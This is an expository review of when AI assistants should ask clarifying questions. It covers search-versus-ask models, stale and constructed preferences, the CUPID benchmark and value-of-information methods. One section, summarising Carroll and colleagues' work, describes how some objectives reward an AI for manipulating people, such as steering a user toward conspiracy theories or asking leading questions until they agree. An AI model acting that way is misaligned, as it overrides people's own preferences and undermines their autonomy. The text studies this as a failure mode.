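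The model has four costs: $w$ for each period in which a task is unfinished, $\kappa$ for notifying the manager, $\eta$ for the manager's time to answer, and $c$ for each search.

Let $p$ be the probability that the requirement is in the records, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

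The denominator is the probability that the first $k$ searches all fail, either because the requirement isn't there or because they missed it. The numerator is the probability that they missed it and the next search finds it. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find.

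For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on the number of failed searches and has two thresholds. The agent searches until it reaches the asking threshold, and then it asks. After asking, it keeps searching whenever the manager is unavailable, until it reaches a separate threshold for giving up. Another search is worthwhile as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

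A successful search saves the manager's answering time and an average wait of $1/a$ periods, each of which costs $w$. The saving doesn't include the notification cost $\kappa$ because the agent has already incurred it.

The example uses $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, with the same $p$ and $\alpha$ as above. A waiting agent gives up searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on $\kappa$, which measures how much a notification bothers the manager. If $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. If $\kappa$ is 3, it asks after one failed search, and if $\kappa$ is 8, after three.

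### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can lead an agent to ask sooner, even though it could do that work first. Suppose $w$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are all 1, $c$ is 0.1 and the manager is available half the time. The records have an even chance of containing the requirement, and a single search is enough to find out.

An agent with no other work should search first. In the model, this has an average cost of 3.10, compared with 3.30 for asking first and searching only if the manager is unavailable. If the agent has one unit of other work, asking first has the lower average cost, at 3.55 compared with 3.60, because the agent can work while the manager answers but not while it searches. When the agent switches to asking first, the probability that the manager has to answer a question rises from 50% to 75%.

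The saving in this example is only about 1%, so getting the order wrong would hardly matter. But the effect on the number of questions seems common. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the manager in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. They conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

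### Which question to answer first

When several agents are waiting, the manager could score each question by its urgency and by how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, then answer the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it depends only on the agent's own task and on general facts about the manager.

Their proof uses three tasks with no other work left. Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B costs 1 per period and has a 10% chance. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the manager can supply the answer. The manager is always available, and searches and questions are cheap. The expected total costs are:

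| Unfinished tasks | Manager answers A first | Manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A, the urgent task, while B's agent searches. If C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first and let A's agent search. A's search will probably succeed, leaving the manager free for C, whereas B's search usually fails, so answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. A and B are the same in both cases, but a score would have to rank A above B in the first and below B in the second.

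Finding the exact best plan means considering every combination of the tasks' states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first works out the lowest expected cost of each task if it had the manager to itself, $V_i$, and of each pair of tasks sharing the manager, $V_{ij}$. The difference

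$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

is the extra cost that the two tasks cause by sharing. For example, if the manager is available half the time and two tasks can only wait for answers, with delay costs of 4 and 1, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average and the extra cost is 2. Adding up all the $V_i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ gives an estimate of future costs, and in each period the policy chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Ten agents require calculations for only 45 pairs.

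On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and at worst 1.87% above it. On average, its cost was 18% lower than always asking the most urgent question without searching, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than letting each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

Most of that saving comes from the calculation made for each task, not from coordination between tasks. A policy that made the same calculation but ignored the other tasks cost only about 1% more on average. Coordination mattered more in larger sets, where the saving over this simpler policy reached 12% on average with 48 tasks. In a test with language-model agents and a scripted manager, coordination saved 11% on average when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. That average comes from only ten sets of four tasks,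 and the results varied a lot.

Wang and colleagues assume that the policy is given the correct values of $p$, $\alpha$ and $a$. A real assistant would have to estimate how often a person is available. In one set of tasks, an estimate that was 0.2 too low raised the policy's cost to as much as 10% above the optimum. They also assume that every agent knows exactly which requirement it lacks and never acts on a guess.

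Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the manager's answers are always correct. In the model, a question can delay other questions but can't make the manager answer them less carefully. If people become careless after dozens of questions, as the testers did, the policy will ask too often, because the pairwise calculation leaves out each question's effect on later answers. The model also treats whatever a successful search finds as correct, although a record may be out of date. For example, last summer's receipts might show that the person bought seeded grapes every week, before they had a toddler.

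## Preferences that change after the answer

Answers can go out of date. Suppose the assistant asks on Monday whether a person wants grapes with or without seeds, and they say seedless. On Saturday they complain that seedless grapes taste of nothing. When the assistant points out the contradiction, they say it depends on their mood. That can mean at least four things, and how much the assistant should ask depends on which one they mean.

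The preference may be stable but depend on *context*. Perhaps the person always wants seedless grapes on weeknights and seeded ones at weekends, when there is time to deal with the seeds. In that case, Monday's answer was incomplete, and once the assistant knows the rule, it only has to check the calendar.

The person may have been in a *passing state*, such as being too tired on Monday to deal with the seeds. Their answer was right for that day, so the assistant should use it then and stop relying on it afterward.

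They may also have had a *lasting change* in taste. They tried a friend's seeded grapes on Thursday and no longer want seedless ones. Monday's answer is now a *stale answer*, one that was right when they gave it but no longer matches what they want. The assistant should ask again, replace the old answer, and perhaps check related ones, such as whether they still want seedless watermelon.

Or the person may have had no preference before the assistant asked, and said "seedless" because they had to say something. Further questions won't uncover a preference the person doesn't have, and asking again could produce the opposite answer even though nothing about the person has changed.

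Any of these explanations could account for two conflicting answers. The assistant could ask "Just for today, or from now on?" to distinguish a passing state from a lasting change. This question won't help much if the person is making up their answers, because they can make up that one too.

### How quickly answers go stale

A simple model shows what it would take to keep answers up to date. Let $h$ be the probability that a preference with two options flips on any given day, and let $p_t$ be the probability that an answer is still right after $t$ days. The answer will be right tomorrow if it is right today and the preference doesn't flip, or if it is wrong today and the preference flips back:

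$$p_{t+1} = (1-h)\,p_t + h\,(1-p_t)$$

Subtracting ½ from both sides shows that the gap between $p_t$ and ½ shrinks by a factor of $1-2h$ each day. The answer starts out right, so $p_0 = 1$ and

$$p_t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2h)^t$$

If $h$ is 0.05, the preference flips once every 20 days on average. An answer is 95% likely to still be right after one day, 74% after a week, 61% after two weeks and 52% after a month, which is barely better than chance.

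If a person has 500 preferences like this, re-asking about each one every fortnight takes about 36 questions a day, indefinitely. At 20 seconds an answer, that is 12 minutes a day, not counting the disruption from being interrupted. Even then, the answers are barely better than guesses by the end of each fortnight. Keeping every answer at least 90% likely to be right would mean re-asking every two days, which takes 250 questions and 83 minutes a day.

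The result depends heavily on $h$. If each preference flips about once every three years ($h$ = 0.001), an answer stays more than 90% likely to be correct for 111 days, and four or five questions a day are enough. Learning theory offers guarantees that a learner can eventually stop asking, but they typically assume a fixed mentor (the person who shows the right action when asked), which amounts to setting $h$ to zero.

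The model also assumes that flips in either direction are equally likely. This doesn't fit someone who wants seedless grapes nine days out of ten. An assistant that always buys that person seedless grapes will be right 90% of the time without asking again.

### Asking about the mood instead

The count of 36 questions a day applies if the 500 preferences flip independently. If they all depend on whether the person is tired, the assistant can learn two answers for each preference, one for tired days and one for rested days. That takes 1,000 questions, or about five and a half hours, though the assistant can ask them as cases arise. After that, it only needs to ask once a day whether the person is tired.

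It may not need even that. The assistant could look for cues, such as unusually short messages or a calendar full of meetings. Suppose these cues identify the person's mood correctly on 80% of days, and the mood itself flips with probability 0.05 a day. The cues will match the previous day's mood about 77% of the time, and when they do, they will be right nearly 99% of the time. An assistant that asks only when they don't match will ask about one day in four. (This assumes that the cues are no less reliable on days when the mood changes, which may be optimistic.)

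One drawback is that an assistant that misreads the user's mood will make several mistakes on the same day, such as buying the wrong grapes, booking the wrong restaurant and declining the wrong invitation. Some people will also find a daily question less intrusive than software that analyzes how they type.

All of this assumes the assistant has found the right cause. A preference that seems to change because the person is tired might instead depend on who is coming to dinner.

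### Finding the right context in past conversations

An assistant could try to work out from earlier conversations what a preference depends on, instead of asking. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this. In one of its examples, a researcher revising a paper wants to stress classical methods when working with Dr Chen, after past disagreements, and computational methods when working with Dr Park, who favours them. The researcher never states this as a rule, but reveals it in complaints about the assistant's drafts.

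The test contains 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. Language models wrote the conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The simulated user named the relevant person, place or object at the start, then gave indirect feedback until the assistant's response fully met the preference. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preference and that the new request did not. Kim and colleagues revised about 9% of the histories.

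The histories are of three types, with 252 of each. In *consistent* histories, at least one earlier conversation shares the new request's context and preference. *Contrastive* histories add a different context with the opposite preference, as with Dr Chen and Dr Park. In *changing* histories, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context.

Each model had to describe the preference that applied to the new request. Kim and colleagues measured precision (how much of the model's description was correct) and recall (how much of the real preference it covered). The table shows F1, which combines the two into a score out of 100. For the last column, the models received only the earlier conversations that shared the relevant preference.

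| Model | All histories | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 44.3 | 51.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 44.4 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| o3-mini | 39.5 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 57.1 |
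| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.9 | 31.3 | 47.3 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

The models date from 2023 (Mistral 7B) to early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Removing the irrelevant conversations raised every model's score by about 18 to 30 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right context. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% applied a preference from the wrong context.

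Kim and colleagues expected changing preferences to be especially hard, but eight of the ten models did best on them, probably because the models favoured recent conversations, where the new preference appears. Going by the latest answer works well after a lasting change of taste, but it fails when a preference depends on context and the last conversation happened to be about Dr Park.

The models had more trouble knowing the preference than acting on it. When they also had to carry out the new request, the best average score was 7.7 out of 10. When Kim and colleagues told them the preference, every model except the smallest scored at least 8.7.

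Real life is harder than this test in at least one respect, because each simulated user has a definite preference and states the context that determines it. Real people seldom mention context such as being tired when they make a request.

### Answers that the question helps to create

In the cases so far, the person already had a preference for the assistant to find. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of psychological research, Slovic argues that people often construct preferences while answering instead of recalling existing ones.

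His main evidence is a series of experiments in which two ways of asking the same question get opposite answers. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered two bets using chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both bets win nine chips on average. The gamblers split about equally when asked to choose between them. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

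Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the chances of winning when they choose. In line with this, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. Economists suspected a flaw in the experiments and tried better incentives and other controls, but the reversals persisted.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as the review, describes people as constructing preferences from "whatever cues are available", which can lead them astray. An assistant's own question is one of those cues. "Seeded or seedless?" and "How much extra would you pay for seedless?" might get conflicting answers from the same person a minute apart. Neither answer is out of date, so the assistant can't settle the conflict by keeping the more recent one.

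The timing of a question can also affect the answer. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, then choose between two job offers and rate the same features again. After choosing, the students rated the good points of their chosen job as better and its bad points as less bad. A week later, the ratings had returned to roughly where they started. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes.

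The importance that students gave to each aspect of a job returned less clearly to its earlier level. For aspects on which the chosen job was worse, importance fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale of 0 to 8, and was still 4.8 a week later. But the results for the ratings suggest that an assistant shouldn't store what someone says in the middle of a decision as their usual view, since a person who has just chosen seedless grapes may briefly believe that they hate seeds.

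### Helping people work out what they want

If people sometimes have no preference to report, an assistant may need to help them form one. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) make this argument about shopping assistants in *Beyond expert users*. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't say what lug depth they want if they don't know that boots have lugs (the raised parts of the sole) or that lug depth affects which terrain is safe.

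They divide features into three kinds according to what a person needs before forming a preference. For some, such as price, a question is enough. For others, people need to see examples, and for the rest they need an explanation, as they might for the difference between two fabrics.

They tested this on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, so an assistant can't keep one list of things to explain to everyone.

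These figures show that people gave an answer after getting help, but not that the answer would have been the same a week later or that it led to a better sweater. In the job experiment, after all, people's ratings shifted quickly and then back.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which language-model agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated shoppers. An agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, then searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target item, which a real customer bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it knew all of the shopper's preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas.

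Part of this drop comes from the benchmark's design, because the simulated shoppers cannot answer certain questions until the agent has shown examples or explained something. But the agents also almost never explained anything, though they asked plenty of questions. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%, so better descriptions helped without a more capable model.

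*Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to assistants in general. The paper calls it a *Fantasia interaction* when an assistant commits to one interpretation of a request that may be only an early sign of what the person wants. The name comes from the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and it floods the room.

They suggest several reasons why people make requests before they have worked out their goals. Typing a request is quicker than thinking it through, people don't always know what kinds of help an assistant can give, and much of what they want is hard to put into words. For example, if someone asks for a draft of a personal statement, the first draft may fix the structure and themes of later ones. That makes acting provisionally and asking afterwards less safe than it seemed in the grapes example, because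 the person can reject the draft but may already be thinking in its terms.

Jo and colleagues want assistants to slow down in such cases, for example by suggesting other kinds of help or helping the person break down their goal. Their paper sets out a position and a research agenda, and it doesn't measure how often these failures happen or whether the extra steps would be worth the time. Discussing someone's preferences before every fruit purchase will soon be more trouble than occasionally getting fruit with seeds. The assistant might also decide that someone hasn't thought hard enough when they simply want the draft.

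### Many everyday preferences are stable enough

The evidence on constructed preferences is weaker for everyday errands than it may seem. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments. Most people already have a preference about something as familiar as seeds. He also reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Weekly shopping provides repetition and feedback, but the penalties are mild.

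The sweater study also supports asking, since participants could answer some of the questions directly. In the job experiment, ratings returned to their earlier levels, which suggests that people often have fairly steady views that a decision changes only briefly. If so, an assistant should ask about recurring choices at a calm moment and keep the answer for a long time.

These studies don't provide a value of $h$ for everyday preferences, but an assistant could estimate one by repeating a few old questions. If 95% of answers are the same after 30 days, the flip model gives an $h$ of about 0.0018. Keeping 500 such answers at least 90% reliable would take about eight questions a day, and fewer if the assistant drops the ones that hardly matter.

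Some of the 5% that differ might be answers that people made up on the spot. To check, the assistant could repeat a few questions within the hour. If nearly as many answers differ after an hour as after a month, the cause probably isn't a change of taste, and asking every month won't help.

### When asking changes the preference

A question may also change the preference it is meant to measure. Someone who has never thought about seeds may start to worry about them after an assistant asks whether the guests will mind.

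The assistance game treats the person's preference parameters θ as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) lets θ change from one step to the next, and θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action by the AI can affect both the world and θ. An AI system *influences* someone if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. The paper deals with AI actions in general, but asking a question is also an action, so even a polite, neutral question can count as influence.

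When a person's preferences change after they answer, it is hard to decide which version of the person the assistant should try to satisfy. In one example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Asking "Just for today, or from now on?" doesn't settle the matter, because the earlier Alice wanted the assistant to refuse either way.

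One option is to judge each step by what the person wants at that step, which means maximizing

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $R_\theta$ is the value that a person with preferences θ puts on taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and ending up in state $s_{t+1}$. Carroll and colleagues show how this can reward manipulation. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure (−100), but it turns him into someone who values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system scores best by changing him. An assistant trained in this way to satisfy people could similarly learn to ask "Seedless is fine, isn't it?" until they agree, if people who want seedless grapes are easier to please.

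Another option is to replace $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$, what the person wanted at the start. This corresponds to an assistant that asks once and keeps to the answer. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him believing them, even if he later begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They add that relearning preferences from time to time may not fix it, because someone the system has influenced may sincerely repeat the influenced preference. Asking again can therefore correct an outdated answer but fail to reveal how an earlier question influenced the person.

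They compare eight possible objectives, including these two, and find problems with all of them. Some objectives reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that they often permit only inaction. The most careful one permits a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as inaction. In Bob's example and many others, that rule permits only inaction. The examples are small and invented, with known preferences, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

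Avoiding all influence would also rule out much of what Saracay and colleagues recommend. Explaining lug depth to new hikers changes what they want, and they will probably be grateful. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence is sometimes the purpose, as with a tutor or a therapist. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

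An assistant can at least check whether its wording is pushing people. It could put "seeded" first for half of its users and "seedless" first for the rest. If 60% choose seedless when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the order accounts for the 15-point difference, and a single answer is weaker evidence than it looks. But this test can't measure the effect of asking the question in the first place. Not asking can also change preferences. Someone who gets seedless grapes every week for a year may come to think of seeds as a defect. Measuring influence against inaction requires deciding what counts as inaction, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice.

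## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An assistant needs a better reason to ask a question than being unsure, because the answer might not change what it does, or might change it in a way that hardly matters to the person. In the mid-twentieth century, decision theorists worked out how to quantify the benefit of an answer, and an assistant can weigh that benefit against the burden of asking.

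### How to value an answer

The theory of the value of information began with decisions such as whether to pay for a test or a survey before committing to a plan. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), measured this value as the expected gain in utility from having the information. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) extended the idea to reducing or removing any uncertainty.

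Let θ stand for what the person wants, as in the assistance game, and let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the assistant gives to each possibility. Let $U(a,\theta)$ be the value of action $a$ to a person with preferences θ. If the assistant acts now, it should pick the action with the highest expected value, which is worth

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$$

Now suppose it asks a question first. Each possible answer $y$ would change its probabilities to $b_y$, and a different action might then be best. Before asking, the assistant doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages over them. The value of information is the difference between this average and the value of acting now, and the assistant should ask only if that difference exceeds the cost $c$ of the question:

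$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b) \;>\; c$$

In the hotel example the difference was 8, so the robot should ask if the question costs the guest less than that.

The difference is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal proof, which assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows and that the assistant draws the right conclusions from the answer. Both assumptions can fail. For example, a question may change what the person wants, or the assistant may treat a careless "yes" as permission.

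The same calculation is often easier in terms of *regret*, meaning how much worse an action turns out than the best one available for that person in that case. A complete and truthful answer would reduce regret to zero, so no question can be worth more than the expected regret of the best action the assistant could take without asking.

### Grapes, nuts and half a minute

Suppose answering a question takes the person 0.5 minutes. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that they want seedless grapes and a 40% chance that they want seeded ones, and the wrong kind would cause 0.5 minutes of regret. If it buys seedless grapes, the expected regret is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 minutes. Asking would take more time than the regret it could prevent, so the assistant should buy the seedless grapes even though it is far from sure. Over 100 such decisions, guessing would cause about 20 minutes of regret, while asking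 would take 50 minutes.

Suppose the person wants the assistant to order lunch for a guest, and the only dish left contains nuts. There is a 1% chance that the guest is allergic, and the person would know whether they are. Serving nuts to an allergic guest would cause a regret of 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days), a rough stand-in for a medical emergency. Ordering nothing for a guest with no allergy would cause a regret of 20 minutes. The expected regret is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 minutes for ordering the dish and 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 minutes for ordering nothing, so without an answer the assistant should order nothing. An answer would remove the remaining 19.8 minutes of expected regret, which is about 40 times the burden of asking, so the assistant should ask even though it is 99% sure that the guest has no allergy.

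Finally, suppose the kitchen can leave the nuts out. This makes the dish slightly duller, which causes a regret of 0.3 minutes if the guest has no allergy. The expected regret is 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 minutes, which is less than the burden of asking, so the assistant should order the dish without nuts and not ask. The allergy is as likely and as dangerous as before, but the assistant can now avoid the risk with little regret.

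If the kitchen can leave the nuts out, the question isn't worth asking, however likely an allergy is, because the loss from leaving them out is never more than 0.3 minutes. If the kitchen can't, the question is worth asking when the probability of an allergy is between 0.01% and 97.5%.

These figures assume that the person answers correctly. If they forget 10% of allergies but never report one that doesn't exist, the value of asking falls from 19.8 minutes to 14.8. If they forget more than about 40%, it falls to zero, because ordering nothing is then the best choice even after they say that the guest can eat nuts. Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands far more often than that, though people would presumably be more careful about a guest's allergy.

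### Why being confident is not enough

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the assistant's confidence falls below some threshold, such as 90%. In the examples above, the assistant is only 60% sure about the grapes, so it would ask, which wastes 0.3 minutes on average. It is 99% sure that there is no allergy, so it would not ask. If it then acts on its most likely guess, it serves the nuts, with an expected regret of 50 minutes, whereas asking would have taken 0.5 minutes.

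Changing the threshold doesn't help. The assistant asks about the allergy only if the threshold is above 99%, but then it also asks about the grapes. It still asks about the allergy even when the kitchen can leave the nuts out, because that option doesn't change its confidence that the guest has no allergy.

*KnowNo* (2023) is an earlier method for robots that uses a calibrated threshold to decide when to ask for help. Probability estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often things happen, so that, for example, things given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. Even with a calibrated estimate of 99%, an assistant still needs to know what happens in the other 1% of cases.

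Thresholds can work well for a single task with known stakes, such as LookOut's scheduling. A general-purpose assistant would have to derive new thresholds for each decision, which amounts to calculating the value of information.

### Trying the rule with language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the rule on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, an agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In a medical version based on real doctor-patient conversations, it had to identify one of 15 conditions, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The other two tasks were predicting which of three flights a user would prefer and shopping online from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt".

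The agent first uses a language model to assign a probability to each possible answer (each animal, for example). In the guessing games, the model then generates five yes/no questions and predicts how the user would reply to each one if each animal were the right one. For every possible reply, the agent updates the probabilities and estimates how well it could then guess. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the agent guesses.

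Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two games, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the agent using the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed "alpaca" with only 55% confidence. A method with a 90% threshold continued until question 17 and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the agent was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, which was wrong. The threshold method would have stopped there, but the value-of-information method kept asking and changed its diagnosis after 13 questions. Like the assistant with the grapes and the nuts, it stopped early when little was at stake and continued when more was.

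The overall results are good but less clear-cut than those for these two games. Using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and using a confidence threshold. They report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because they chose each alternative's best setting after seeing the results for every setting. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined.

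| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method loses at the two highest costs. At 0.20 it does worse than never asking. Not asking is always an option, so this shouldn't happen on average if the method estimates the value of questions correctly. The most likely explanation is that it overestimated the value of its questions.

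Some of the "matches" are also narrow losses for the method. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the guessing games, well above the best threshold (11.49) but slightly below asking as many questions as the game allowed (14.40). The exact margins deserve little weight, because another table in the paper, apparently for the same model, games and costs, lists the method's lead at a cost of 0.05 as 0.26 instead of 1.36.

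Dong and colleagues' method requires someone to supply a penalty for asking a question and a value for each outcome, and in their experiments they simply set these numbers. They still call the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold.

### When the person can correct a mistake

Asking first may be unnecessary when a mistake is easy to correct, as many are. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that an email should be formal. Answering a question would take the person 0.5 minutes, and reading and correcting a draft in the wrong tone would take one minute. If the assistant writes the formal draft without asking, the person will spend 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 minutes on average reading and correcting a wrong draft. This is less than the 0.5 minutes needed to answer a question, so the assistant should not ask.

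REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, accounts for the possibility that the person will correct a response afterward. A language model suggests several interpretations of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The method then simulates how the person would answer a question, or correct a finished response, under each interpretation. It asks only if the expected result of asking first, after accounting for the effort involved, is better than that of acting now and perhaps receiving a correction.

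Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. A language model played the user, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering without asking any questions scored 0.495, and REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553 after asking about two to six questions. A variant that aimed to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not this improved the answer, asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540.

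When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions. At the largest word budget, it averaged 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, down from 5.6 questions without corrections. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible.

REVOIR wasn't always the best method. With the same small model, a method that generated 20 responses, took a majority vote on whether to ask, and picked the best response scored 0.564, though it used more than three times as much computation. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly beat every method that asked questions. That model tended to list every film and its actor, and the grading didn't penalize long answers. Like leaving out the nuts, listing every film works under every interpretation, and the user only has to read a little more.

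The other test involved cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR, using Llama-3.1-70B and examples from other users, satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A policy of always asking did about six points worse than REVOIR.

All of these users were language models. REVOIR held up when the simulated user gave unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had people judge whether the last answer was satisfactory in 89 of the film-style conversations. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 conversations, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real people may therefore accept more first attempts than the simulated users did, which would make acting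 without asking look even better.

### Whether people ask for the same reasons

If people already ask questions roughly when the value of information is high, an assistant that follows the same rule should feel natural to work with. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments to test whether people ask this way.

In one experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one category (such as soft drinks), or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either a few drinks or twice as many, and the customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one of them. When the list was long, uncertainty about what the customer wanted made people ask more often. When the list was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to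 how often they asked, and people who were unsure tended to list everything.

Expected regret explains this pattern well. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the responses to estimate how much people lose by listing everything and how likely they are to guess the wrong category. On a scale where the perfect answer is worth 1, listing everything loses about 0.32 when the list is long and about 0.11 when it is short. A guess at the category is wrong about 49% of the time when the customer's preference is unknown and 17% when it is fairly clear. With the long list, the lowest expected regret is therefore 0.32 when the preference is unknown, from listing everything, and 0.17 when it is fairly clear, from guessing. With the short list, it is 0.11 either way, because listing everything loses less than guessing.

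The second experiment fits less well. The researchers asked 120 people, two of whom they excluded, to imagine following an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action. The rating for asking which cabinet rose by about 20 points when there was any doubt about what the speaker meant. It didn't rise further with more doubt, although the chance of opening the wrong cabinet goes from a half with two cabinets to two thirds with three.

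How serious a mistake would be also mattered less than it should under the rule. In some scenarios a mistake meant opening the wrong cabinet, and in others breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking were only about 4.5 points higher when the mistake was serious. Opening a second cabinet takes a few seconds, so the minutes rule would hardly ever justify asking which one to open.

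People seem to respond to both doubt and stakes, but more coarsely than the calculation prescribes. They were also rating imaginary choices, and asking had no downside for them. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the downside of asking, and they fitted their model only to the first experiment. The model accounted for how often people asked a question but not for all of their other answers, partly because participants tended to choose whichever category came last in the description.

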